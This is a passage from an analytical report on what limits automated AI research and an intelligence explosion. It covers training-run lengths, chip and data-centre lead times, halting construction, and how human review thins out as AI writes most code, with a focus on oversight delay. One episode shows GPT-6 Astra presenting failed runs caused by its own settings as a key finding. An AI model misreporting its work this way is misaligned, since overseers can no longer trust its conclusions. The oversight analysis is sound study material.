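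Trammell proposes an experiment in which researchers give increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed period. They could then see at what size extra agents mostly duplicate or interfere with one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

The experiment would have to separate the progress lost by working in parallel from the progress lost because the problem gets harder. It could compare a hundred agents working for one day with one agent working for a hundred days. Both setups use a hundred agent-days of work, so if the hundred agents make less progress, the shortfall comes from working at the same time. METR's NanoGPT test, described earlier, measured returns to spending, so it can't separate the two effects.

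### Making runs faster

Agents are already very good at speeding up small training programs. The average speedup in Anthropic's repeated test rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold in under a year. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) shows how such large gains can arise. It describes a small model that makes predictions from tables of data. Successive improvements cut its training time from 74 minutes to 0.92, an 81-fold speedup. The fastest version needed 22 times fewer training datasets and processed each one 3.7 times as fast. The original program left plenty of room for improvement because it handled one dataset at a time and used unnecessarily precise arithmetic.

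Full-scale runs have less room for speedups from better code. Olmo 3's training used about 41% of its chips' theoretical peak speed, so even perfect code would have run the same calculations only 2.4 times as fast. EngGPT2's pretraining used about 21%, which leaves room for a nearly fivefold speedup. A 52-fold speedup would need a method that gets the same result with far fewer operations, or with operations that each take far less time.

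Anthropic's test also depends on quick feedback, because Claude repeatedly rewrites the code, runs it and times it. If each run took 30 days, Claude could do this only 12 times a year, so it would have to try most ideas on small models and hope that the gains carried over to larger ones. The test still compares models consistently, and it shows that they have become much better at this kind of work.

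Larger systems have also become faster. The Olmo team made its reinforcement learning four times as fast through better methods and software. This speedup is much smaller than 52-fold, but it applies to a step that takes days or weeks in a real cycle.

### Making runs shorter or skipping them

Laboratories can also choose shorter runs. Eth and Davidson treat the length of a run as a compromise between finishing early, the cost of computing and other considerations. If a laboratory's runs take two months and its algorithms become 30 times as efficient, it could use a threefold gain to finish in 20 days and the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. If it shortened every run this way, run lengths could approach zero, so Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it.

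Faster progress makes shorter runs more attractive. A company that starts a run later can use better algorithms and chips, but has less time to train before a given finishing date. If those improvements compound at a rate *g*, the best run length is 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that computing per dollar rises 1.35-fold. At those rates, *g* is about 1.4 per year and the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the longest worthwhile run would be about 32 days.

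*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* challenges the theory behind this limit. It finds that past runs fit most of the theory's limits, but that the data don't support its account of how researchers choose run lengths. The formula therefore describes companies' incentives better than it forecasts run lengths. Even so, a company whose models go out of date in weeks has an obvious reason not to spend three months training one.

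Developers can improve a model through post-training, without a new pretraining run. The Olmo team produced Olmo 3.1 by continuing reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 chips, about a fifth of its cluster. Transformer reports that, for a time, training models to reason offered gains comparable to those from larger pretraining runs at a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, thought there was still a lot of easy progress to make in reasoning, but expected pretraining to matter again once that progress became harder.

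Eth and Davidson also point to better prompts and tools, and to new ways of modifying parts of an existing model. They acknowledge that these alternatives might all fail to sustain progress. If some skills can come only from a new base model, the full cycle would still limit how fast those skills improve.

### How much retraining slows an acceleration

Forethought's 2025 note on retraining estimates how much the need to train new models would slow a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software at an accelerating pace without more chips. Its median guess is that, without retraining, software efficiency would have to double about five times for the pace of progress to double. Retraining would raise this to about six, because the laboratory would have to use one doubling to halve the length of its training runs, so the acceleration would take only about 20% longer.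 The slowdown would be proportionally much larger if one doubling were enough without retraining, because retraining would raise the number to two.

This calculation assumes that runs have been getting shorter as progress speeds up. Forethought also built a simple simulation in which runs are still long when AI takes over the research and software progress suddenly becomes about ten times as fast as today. The table shows how many months simulated capability then takes to become infinite. In reality, some other limit would stop the growth first.

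| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

From these results, Forethought concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely if training runs still take about three months when automation arrives, but much more plausible if runs have already fallen to a month or less, or if gains that need no retraining are large. Epoch AI's data show that runs were getting longer until recently, which favours the slower scenarios if automation comes suddenly. But companies could shorten their runs quickly, and Arcee AI has trained a large model in 30 days.

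The estimate also assumes that laboratories can spread training over enough chips. Forethought warns that retraining could slow progress much more if they can't. A method that needs less text or a smaller model would still help, because training would take fewer or shorter steps. But eventually exchanging results between chips would take up nearly all of each step, and reducing the arithmetic further would barely shorten it.

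### Physical floors and current habits

The minimum time for a training run is the number of steps multiplied by the shortest physically possible time per step. Steps can't be arbitrarily short because a model's layers have to calculate in order, signals take time to travel between chips, and a model trained on its own attempts has to finish them first. A run with ten times as much text as Olmo 3's would need roughly a million steps if the square-root rule holds, which would take 12 days at one second per step. With another six days for post-training, a laboratory with enough chips could build a new model in under three weeks. This estimate is rough because larger models may need longer steps and better methods may need fewer steps.

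Most of the remaining time reflects how companies choose to work. Arcee AI's run lasted just over 30 days because that was all the time on those machines its budget would pay for. Laboratories divide their chips among many jobs, wait for a new run to begin, and use most efficiency gains to make models better rather than to finish them sooner. Final training runs used just under a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. If the company had put all its research chips on final runs, and training could use that many at once, it could have completed that year's runs in about 35 days.

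A company that wanted a shorter cycle would therefore have to interrupt other research, accept less capable models or buy more chips. These drawbacks help explain why cycles still take months. But if *T* fell from 120 days to 20, the shortest time in which a lead could double would also fall sixfold. Overseers who plan around a three-month training run need to know whether the company could concentrate its chips on a single run, because it could do so without inventing anything new.

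## Data centres, power and chip factories

A laboratory that already uses its chips for its most urgent work can speed up further only with better algorithms or more chips. More chips eventually require new data centres, power supplies and chip factories, which take much longer to build than a model takes to train. The laboratory can complete several research cycles on its existing chips while it waits, so construction limits the yearly growth of its computing power rather than the length of each cycle.

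### Making the chips

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Epoch AI. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output. He added that there were "no shortcuts", in remarks reprinted by SemiWiki, a chip industry website.

Past projects went slightly faster than that. The market research firm TrendForce cites a study in which 635 factories from 1990 to 2020 took an average of 682 days to go from groundbreaking to production. TSMC hopes to build faster still. In October 2026 it announced another factory in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, with production to start in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). But the company may have begun preparing before the announcement, and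 the first chips come well before full output.

The time it takes to build a chip factory depends heavily on location. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about five years from groundbreaking to production. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* attributes this to labour problems, rising costs and cultural barriers. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports an estimate by the engineering company Exyte that building a factory takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Slow permits and the lack of round-the-clock building work explain much of the gap. TrendForce gives 34 months for Europe, for the same reasons.

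TSMC now takes 1.5 to 2 years to construct a factory building in Arizona, according to TrendForce, down from about three for the first one. Fitting out the finished building then takes most of a year. According to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, TSMC planned to start moving machines into its second Arizona factory in the last quarter of 2026 and expects production to begin in the third quarter of 2027.

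Refitting an old factory is quicker. TSMC is installing newer machines in one of its buildings to process another 25,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month within a year. Global Semi Research notes that the project uses existing staff and clean rooms. TSMC could reach 180,000 wafers a month for this type of chip by late 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026). The extra 25,000 is about a seventh of that total.

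Both new and refitted factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to print the finest patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. They arrive more than a year after the order, but until recently ASML took only about 22 weeks to build and test each one, and it is trying to cut that to 15 or 16, as TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports. Most of the wait is therefore for parts and a place in the queue, which makes it largely a rate limit that ASML can ease by producing more.

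ASML can't expand fast enough to clear the queue for its machines soon. In July, ASML (2026) planned to make about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026 and 30% more, or roughly 85, in 2027. It was considering another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring annual output to roughly 110. By October the company expected demand to exceed its planned supply in both 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030.

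Once a factory is running, making a chip takes months rather than years. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers make the logic die, the part of an AI chip that does the calculations, about 16 weeks before the chip ships. Packaging, which joins the die to stacks of fast memory, follows about 8 weeks before shipment, so the memory has to be ready by then.

In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Memory and packaging were the bottleneck, even though packaging capacity had grown from about 14,500 wafers a month to 70,000 in two years. Capacity at the chip factories has since become scarce too. Customers may soon have to wait six quarters for TSMC's newest type of chip, according to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*.

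### Housing and powering them

The shell of a data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build in most of the United States, according to *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (GlobeSt, 2026) reports that the very large sites Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI's durations involve some guesswork, because it works from satellite images and permits. Once a building has a roof, it usually assumes that installing the chips and connecting the network will take another 150 days.

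A company in a hurry can build a data centre much faster than usual. The AI company xAI, now SpaceXAI, built its first Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Epoch AI says a project of that size typically takes about two years. According to Quartz (2026), the company aimed to bring Colossus 2 to a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear power plant, in 12 months.

Getting power to a data centre often takes longer than constructing the building. Lovely cites an average US wait for power of four years. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, models the costs and revenues behind companies' decisions about data centres and finds that the time it takes to get power matters most. A new power plant is not a quick alternative, since large US plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

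Companies avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site or choosing a place that already has a connection. Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre programme, includes examples of both. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes sites that use gas on the premises, and another in Lordstown, Ohio, that will probably use an existing factory's substation.

| Stage | Fast case | Typical case |
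|---|---|---|
| Building a chip factory and starting production | 15–20 months (planned) | 2–3 years |
| Raising it to full output | 1 year | 2 years |
| Refitting an existing factory | under 1 year (planned) | about 2 years |
| Delivery of an EUV machine | just over 1 year | up to 18 months |
| Making, packaging and shipping a chip | about 4 months | about 4 months |
| Building a data centre | 4 months | 1–2 years, and up to 3.6 for the largest |
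| Getting power | little extra wait with an existing connection | about 4 years from the grid |

These times overlap, so the total wait is shorter than their sum. TSMC builds factories before it has orders for every chip they will make, and data-centre developers can apply for power before they start building. In *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October 2026 investor call, Wei says the company sends its own staff to check the progress and power supply of American data centres.

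How long a company waits depends mostly on the stage it must start from. The wait is about half a year if chips and a powered building are available. If the chips need a new factory, that factory can take four years or more to reach full output.

### Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much these waits would slow the growth of AI companies' computing power. Each larger project has to wait for a slower step.

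| Investment in computing | Slowest step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

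Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in computing adds roughly one year to lead times. It put OpenAI's computing at over $15 billion, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. With fewer chips than the old trend implied, laboratories would have to run fewer or smaller experiments, and Epoch AI expected AI progress to slow.

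The delay reaches five years because it accumulates over successive expansions. A trillion dollars is about 67 times $15 billion, a little under two tenfold increases, so adding just one year for each tenfold increase would give a delay of less than two years. Suppose instead that a company with $15 billion of computing grows in 2.2-fold steps that would each take a year without the delay, and each step takes about a third of a year longer than the one before. The first step then takes 1.3 years and the fifth takes 2.7. All five take about ten years instead of five, by which time the company has nearly $800 billion of computing.

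The size of the effect is uncertain. Near the end of the analysis, Epoch AI gives the extra lead time for a tenfold increase as eight months instead of a year, and says four months is plausible. The accumulated delay in the five-step example would fall from about five years to about three and a half with the eight-month figure, or to less than two with the four-month figure.

The delay accumulates only if investors wait to see results before paying for the next expansion. Epoch AI had reason to expect this caution. The returns were very uncertain, and investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. But if a company orders its next data centre before the last one opens, the lead times overlap. Each project still takes longer than the one before, but the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive roughly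 two years late instead of five.

### What companies have built since

Growth at the largest sites has not slowed yet. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in 2025, but this is not directly comparable with the 2.2-fold trend, which measures spending, because it includes gains from cheaper chips.

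Individual projects have run a little late. In May 2026, Quartz reported that Epoch AI expected five sites to reach a gigawatt that year. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) showed only one site above a gigawatt of IT power, which excludes cooling and other overheads. That site, New Carlisle, is used by Anthropic and had 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 had 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. Epoch AI's threshold counts a site's total power, so Colossus 2 would reach a gigawatt if overheads add about 6%, Abilene would if they add about 21%, and every other site would need larger overheads. The forecast looks too optimistic, probably by months rather than years.

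This is a weak test of the lead-time forecast, because developers planned most of the sites that opened in 2026 one or two years earlier. Any slowdown should appear later, when companies need chips that existing factories can't supply. The industry already seems to be nearing that point, given the queues for ASML's machines and TSMC's newest chips. However, faster construction in Arizona and 3-nanometre output running two to three months ahead of expectations suggest that supply could expand somewhat faster.

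The assumption that investors would be cautious has held up less well. Companies are committing money years before they can see the returns. TSMC's capital spending rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025, and the company plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026. Some customers are asking ASML about machines for 2030 before they know whether the 2027 machines will pay off. If spending stays this high, a delay of two years therefore seems more likely than five. A financial crash could make investors cautious again and the delay much longer.

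### Moving chips that already exist

A laboratory can increase its research compute without waiting for new construction by moving existing chips from serving customers to research. This could have roughly doubled OpenAI's research compute in 2025. The move is quick because the laboratory only has to change which programs the chips run. Some of these chips may be too poorly connected for a large training run, but most experiments are small enough to run on them.

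Reassigning chips to training can also hide a slowdown in a laboratory's total supply of compute. According to Epoch AI, laboratories could keep increasing their training compute fivefold a year for another year or two, even as growth in their total supply slows. If the total grows 2.2-fold a year, training's share has to rise about 2.3-fold each year. A share that starts at 10% would reach 23% after one year and 52% after two. It would have to exceed 100% in the third year, so growth in training compute would have to slow. Overseers who watched only the size of training runs would see steady growth until the laboratory ran out of chips to reassign.

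A laboratory can also use chips that another company owns. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. A laboratory that wants far more computing within weeks can therefore rent a working data centre from a willing competitor. Such a deal adds no chips to the industry, but it may give one laboratory enough computing to progress much faster than its overseers expected.

Something similar happens further up the supply chain, though more slowly. AI chips accounted for only about an eighth of advanced logic dies in 2025, so manufacturers could make more of them by using factory space that had served phones and other products. Less of that space is now left to switch. High-performance computing, which includes AI, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones only 21%.

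### Why a halt to building takes effect late

Long lead times slow growth, but they also delay the effect of a decision to stop, because companies continue to receive the chips, machines and buildings they have already ordered.

Suppose that computing power is growing 2.2-fold a year and that companies have already ordered everything due in the next two years. If they place no new orders, computing power will still grow 4.8-fold before it levels off. If the existing orders cover three years, it will grow almost elevenfold. In both cases, halting new orders would not change the number of working chips in the first year.

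Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. At that price, $895 billion would pay for about 20 gigawatts, or nearly twenty sites the size of New Carlisle today. This is only a rough guide to how much growth one company has already arranged, because some of the money may go on renting and running chips rather than on building.

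Investment in chip factories takes even longer to raise output. TSMC expected its 2026 investment to add little to output that year and only slightly more in 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Significantly Higher Capex Over Next 3 Years* (2026). Most of the benefit will therefore come in 2028 or later. The company has nearly 20 factories under construction and expects capacity for its newest chips to more than double in 2027. If AI companies agreed at the end of 2026 to build nothing more, the factories TSMC paid for that year would still be increasing output two years later.

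Companies can withdraw from projects, as OpenAI did from an expansion at Abilene, and local governments can block them, as Lordstown did by banning future data centres. But cancelling a project costs more as it nears completion. The owner of a finished one-gigawatt site has spent about $44 billion and would lose heavily if the site stood idle. When one customer withdraws, another may take over the site or the chips.

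A stop can take effect much sooner if it applies near the end of the chain. Refusing to connect a finished data centre to power keeps its chips out of use immediately. Halting logic die production cuts chip shipments about four months later, and halting factory construction reduces supply only after years. Limits on how much computing a laboratory may use for research wouldn't have to wait for the construction pipeline, but someone would have to check that laboratories obeyed them.

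For a ban on new data centres, the oversight delay, *d*, includes the time until the last of the chips already ordered are in use. If that takes two years, *d* is at least two years, or about six research cycles at the central estimate of *T*. Overseers would therefore have to start the ban long before they needed its full effect.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

Better algorithms would let a laboratory do more with the chips it already has. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI assumes, then after 25 months the same chips could do work that would take ten times as many today. A large data centre takes about that long to build.

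The same tenfold gain takes ten months at the pace Forethought assumes. It takes about two and a half years for frontier models, and almost six for small ones, at the slower rates Gundlach and colleagues found. The slower rates matter here because a laboratory whose chip supply had stopped growing would get less from methods that work best at large scale.

A shortage of chips may also slow the search for better algorithms, depending on how far extra researchers can replace experiment compute. But researchers could still use existing chips for that search. A pause in construction would therefore slow the growth of computing power while algorithms kept improving, perhaps for long enough to cancel out much of the pause's effect.

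### How far AI could speed up building

As far as the companies have explained, recent gains in building speed have had little to do with AI. TSMC's faster construction in Arizona came from experience with local rules and project management. ASML expects to build its machines faster by testing them less and by using clean-room space for production instead of research.

ASML hopes that AI will help. In 2025 it bought about 11% of Mistral, a French AI company, and the two agreed to work on building AI into ASML's machines and speeding up product development, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q3 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). These were plans, and when ASML explained its shorter build times in 2026, it did not mention AI.

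| Stage | Recent gain or target, and the reason given | How AI might shorten it further |
|---|---|---|
| Building EUV machines | from 22 weeks to 15–16 (target), through less testing and reorganised clean rooms | better control software and faster product development |
| Building chip factories | in Arizona, from about 3 years to 1.5–2, through experience | better planning, and later robots |
| Raising factory output | more wafers from existing machines, through better use of capacity | faster diagnosis of faults |
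| Building data centres | 122 days for Colossus 1, against about 2 years | better designs, and later robots |

Nobody has yet shown that AI can deliver the gains in the last column. Epoch AI considered it very speculative that robots or AI-optimised designs could shorten lead times, and expected that companies could not shorten them enough to prevent a slowdown.

Chip design is a natural candidate for AI to speed up because it is largely done on computers. A good AI designer could bring a better chip to the factory sooner, so that each wafer yields more computing power. It wouldn't shorten the 16 weeks from logic die to shipment, and a new manufacturing process takes much longer to prepare. TSMC plans trial production with its next major process in 2027 and volume production in 2028. It won't start using the latest generation of EUV machines until 2030, when it expects them to be mature and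 cheap enough. To shorten these timelines, AI would have to speed up testing and process development as well as circuit design.

Gains in factory yield, the share of chips that work, have a built-in limit. If 80% of the chips on a wafer work, perfect production would raise output by only 25%. The benefit could be larger in a new factory, where yields start low and engineers spend one to two years improving them. Halving that period would bring full output forward by six to twelve months. Speeding up this work seems one of the more plausible uses of AI, since factories produce a lot of measurement data and engineers can try many small changes. But each change still has to go through production before engineers know whether it worked.

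AI could also prepare permit applications and coordinate construction. Exyte estimates that factories take about 19 months longer to build in the United States than in Taiwan, partly because of permits, which gives a rough idea of how much time might be saved. But officials still have to decide on an application, however quickly a company can write it. Epoch AI notes that a company can also save time without AI by starting on permits before it has funding.

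Robots could get more done than human crews on building sites where work stops at night. But they would first have to be built in large numbers, which would take factories, motors and chips. Trammell's point about research, that more workers help only if they have separate tasks, also applies to building sites. Some construction tasks have to be done in order, with foundations before walls and walls before clean rooms.

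If AI eventually made every stage five times as fast, a new chip factory would take about 11 months instead of four to five years, and a data centre about five months instead of two years. A factory would still take two or three research cycles of four months each. But hardware would start to respond to improvements in AI within the same year, which would add another way the loop could speed itself up.

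Speeding up only one stage would help much less. A data centre that takes four months to build still needs chips, and if those chips depend on new EUV machines, the company will wait more than a year for the machines alone. AI could help first with the parts of the chain that need no new physical equipment, such as design and planning. Robots could not save much time until today's factories had built them.

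## People as the slow step: judgement, review and understanding

Human approval is a slow step that a laboratory can drop overnight, unlike building a chip factory. People still do two jobs in the AI research loop. They exercise research judgement by choosing what to work on, which experiments to run and which results to believe, and they check the work before it goes into the next model.

Handing each of these jobs to AI would affect oversight differently. If AI learns to choose good experiments, the research cycle time, *T*, gets shorter. If AI takes over the checking, the oversight delay, *d*, may also get longer, because reading code and results is how staff learn what their systems are doing.

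### Choosing the next step

Decisions about research direction take little effort but can delay a lot of work. An agent that finishes an experiment at two in the morning has to wait until someone picks the next one. If experiments finish at random times and the person in charge works from nine to five on weekdays, the average wait is about 15 hours. A line of research with fifty such decisions in a row would spend about 32 days waiting, roughly a quarter of a 120-day cycle. Researchers can shorten the wait by queuing experiments, and an agent that chose well by itself would remove it.

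Anthropic has tested how well its models choose the next step in research. It picked 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher working with Claude had set off in an unhelpful direction. The sessions involved open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. Each model saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the step from Anthropic's best model in November 2025 in 51% of the comparisons, and the step from its best model in April 2026 in 64%.

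This is a low bar, because the researcher had gone wrong in every case. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's move had been strong, the models had the better idea only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for the April model and a tenth of a researcher's moves are detours, the model would have the better idea about 24% of the time. That share would reach 50% only if about two-thirds of the researcher's moves were detours. A model like this is still useful as a second opinion when someone is stuck, provided they can tell that they are stuck.

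The judge was also a Claude model, and may favour suggestions that resemble its own. Any such bias probably affected both models' scores, so the 13-point rise in five months is more informative than either score alone.

Anthropic argues that research could speed up a great deal even if AI never learned to set directions. It says that big new ideas arrive years apart, and that progress in between mostly comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work. By Amdahl's law, a share of 9% would limit the gain in research labour to 11-fold, and 1% would limit it to 100-fold. But nobody has measured the share, and it could grow, because researchers have many more experiments to choose from when each one takes almost no effort to set up.

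### Running a whole project

Agents need less judgement when a single number measures their progress. In Anthropic's study of weak supervisors, agents closed 97% of the performance gap, while two researchers closed 23%. The agents came up with the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. But people had written the scoring rubric, so the agents could try many things and keep whatever raised the score.

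The agents also worked far more hours, which contributed as much to their better result as better choices did. If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, they closed about 0.29 percentage points of the gap per hour, compared with 0.12 for the agents. The agents were still good value, since an agent-hour cost only about $22 in computing and the last part of the gap was probably harder to close.

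Most research has no such score. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects, and graded the output as they would an employee's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

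In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. This error would have been easy to miss, and it would have misled anyone who read only the conclusions.

In November, Epoch AI published another round with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points from one version to the next, so the remaining gap may close soon. Until then, someone has to find the faulty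 18%, which usually means checking all of the work.

Carrying out an idea can be hard too. When Owen and Bye asked agents to discover a new training technique, they also tried newer models that had probably seen the original paper in training. These models still failed to match its results. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the technique but gave up after several experiments went badly.

### What researchers expect to hold AI back

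For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five. One company researcher called human time a "massive binding constraint" that would disappear once models could evaluate their own answers.

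Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the difficulty lay in validation, because AI can easily produce many ideas but also has to tell the good ones from the bad. A doctoral student said this might be hard to learn because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to spot the exceptions.

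This directly challenges Anthropic's argument. A laboratory that automates everything except choosing ideas will speed up a lot if progress is the sum of many small fixes, but it will mostly produce more mediocre research if a few exceptional ideas account for most progress. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers know the current systems better, but some interviewees pointed out that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies.

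The counts show which constraints people had in mind but don't measure how tight each one is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and they spoke before most of the progress described above. One professor predicted that once people become the bottleneck, companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means". This prediction doesn't depend on the pace of that progress.

### More code than people can read

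The shift in balance between producing work and checking it is clearest in code. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines rather than their value.

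*AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta* (Linford, 2026) lists a November headline that puts Claude's share of Anthropic's new code at over 90%. This may not be an increase, because Anthropic's leaders were already citing 90% or more for a broader count that included scripts and experimental code.

Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Reviewing the fixes is much quicker than writing them, but someone still has to do it, and without Claude the engineer would have spread that review over four years.

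People also need to know less about work to approve it than to do it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that by August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development. This means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The paper points out that a person can do all three without understanding the result.

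Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, which warns that review will limit AI development as a whole if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it.

### How a review queue behaves

Suppose a team of reviewers can clear 100 changes a day. If changes arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the standard formula for the average wait in days, including the review itself, is

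1 / (changes cleared per day − changes arriving per day)

| Changes arriving per day | Average wait | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 120 | grows without end | grows by 20 a day |

The formula treats the team as a single very fast reviewer, so real waits would be somewhat longer, but they would rise in the same way. Going from 95 to 99 changes a day adds about 4% to the work but makes the wait five times as long. The problem is hard to see coming, because a team receiving 80 changes a day seems comfortable, yet a quarter more work would create a backlog that never clears.

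A single one-day wait adds little to a four-month research cycle, but waits add up when each change needs approval before the next can begin. A chain of fifty such changes spends 2.5 days in review at 80 arrivals a day, 10 days at 95 and 50 days at 99.

This kind of queue is mostly a rate limit, and a laboratory that is only slightly over capacity can ease it by adding a few reviewers. With 99 arrivals a day, adding 10% more reviewers cuts the average wait from a day to about two hours. But if the amount of code increased eightfold, a team that can review 100 changes a day and used to receive 40 would receive 320 and fall behind by 220 every day. After a month it would have 6,600 changes waiting, which is 66 days of work.

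No laboratory would let this go on for long. It could slow the agents to the reviewers' pace, in which case review would limit the whole loop, or it could review each change less carefully. To handle 320 changes a day with an average wait of 0.05 days, the team would have to be able to review 340 a day, which would leave about 29% of the former time for each one.

Moving engineers from writing code to reviewing it adds only a limited amount of review capacity. If they used to spend a fifth of their time on review and now spend all their time on it, capacity rises fivefold. To review eight times as much code, they would still have to read 1.6 times as fast as before. Anthropic's eightfold figure counts code that has already passed whatever review the company requires, so review has not kept output there at its old level. Either people now review far more than they did, or they give each line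 less attention.

### How closely people still read

Public data suggest that people now pay less attention when reviewing code, at least outside the leading companies. Bodkin and colleagues studied code review in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026. Developers propose changes in bundles called pull requests, which others can comment on before someone merges them. The study covered 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. By the end of the study period, at least 17% of merged pull requests showed traces of AI use.

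Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code than before, but human reviewers made fewer comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for the rest.

Contributors who showed signs of using AI submitted about three times as much code as in 2024, and each line received about a third as many comments, which suggests that the total number of comments stayed roughly the same. This estimate is crude because the code figure is a median across contributors, while the comment rate pools all the pull requests that people reviewed. But it is what we would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and spread it over more code.

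The share of pull requests that a person formally reviewed has held up better. It stayed at about 80% where there was no sign of AI use and was typically about 8 percentage points lower where there was. A few very active contributors probably account for this gap, because it disappears when each contributor counts equally. Review coverage was lowest for the 42 accounts that used automation to submit pull requests in bulk, each with at least 300 merged in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and under 30% at the lowest point since. In a fixed set of active projects, the share fell less, to about 40%.

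Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer may read carefully and find nothing to say, and automated tools may now catch the small errors that used to attract most comments. The study didn't measure how long people spent reading. Open-source projects also differ from AI companies, which can order their staff to review code but are under more pressure to move fast.

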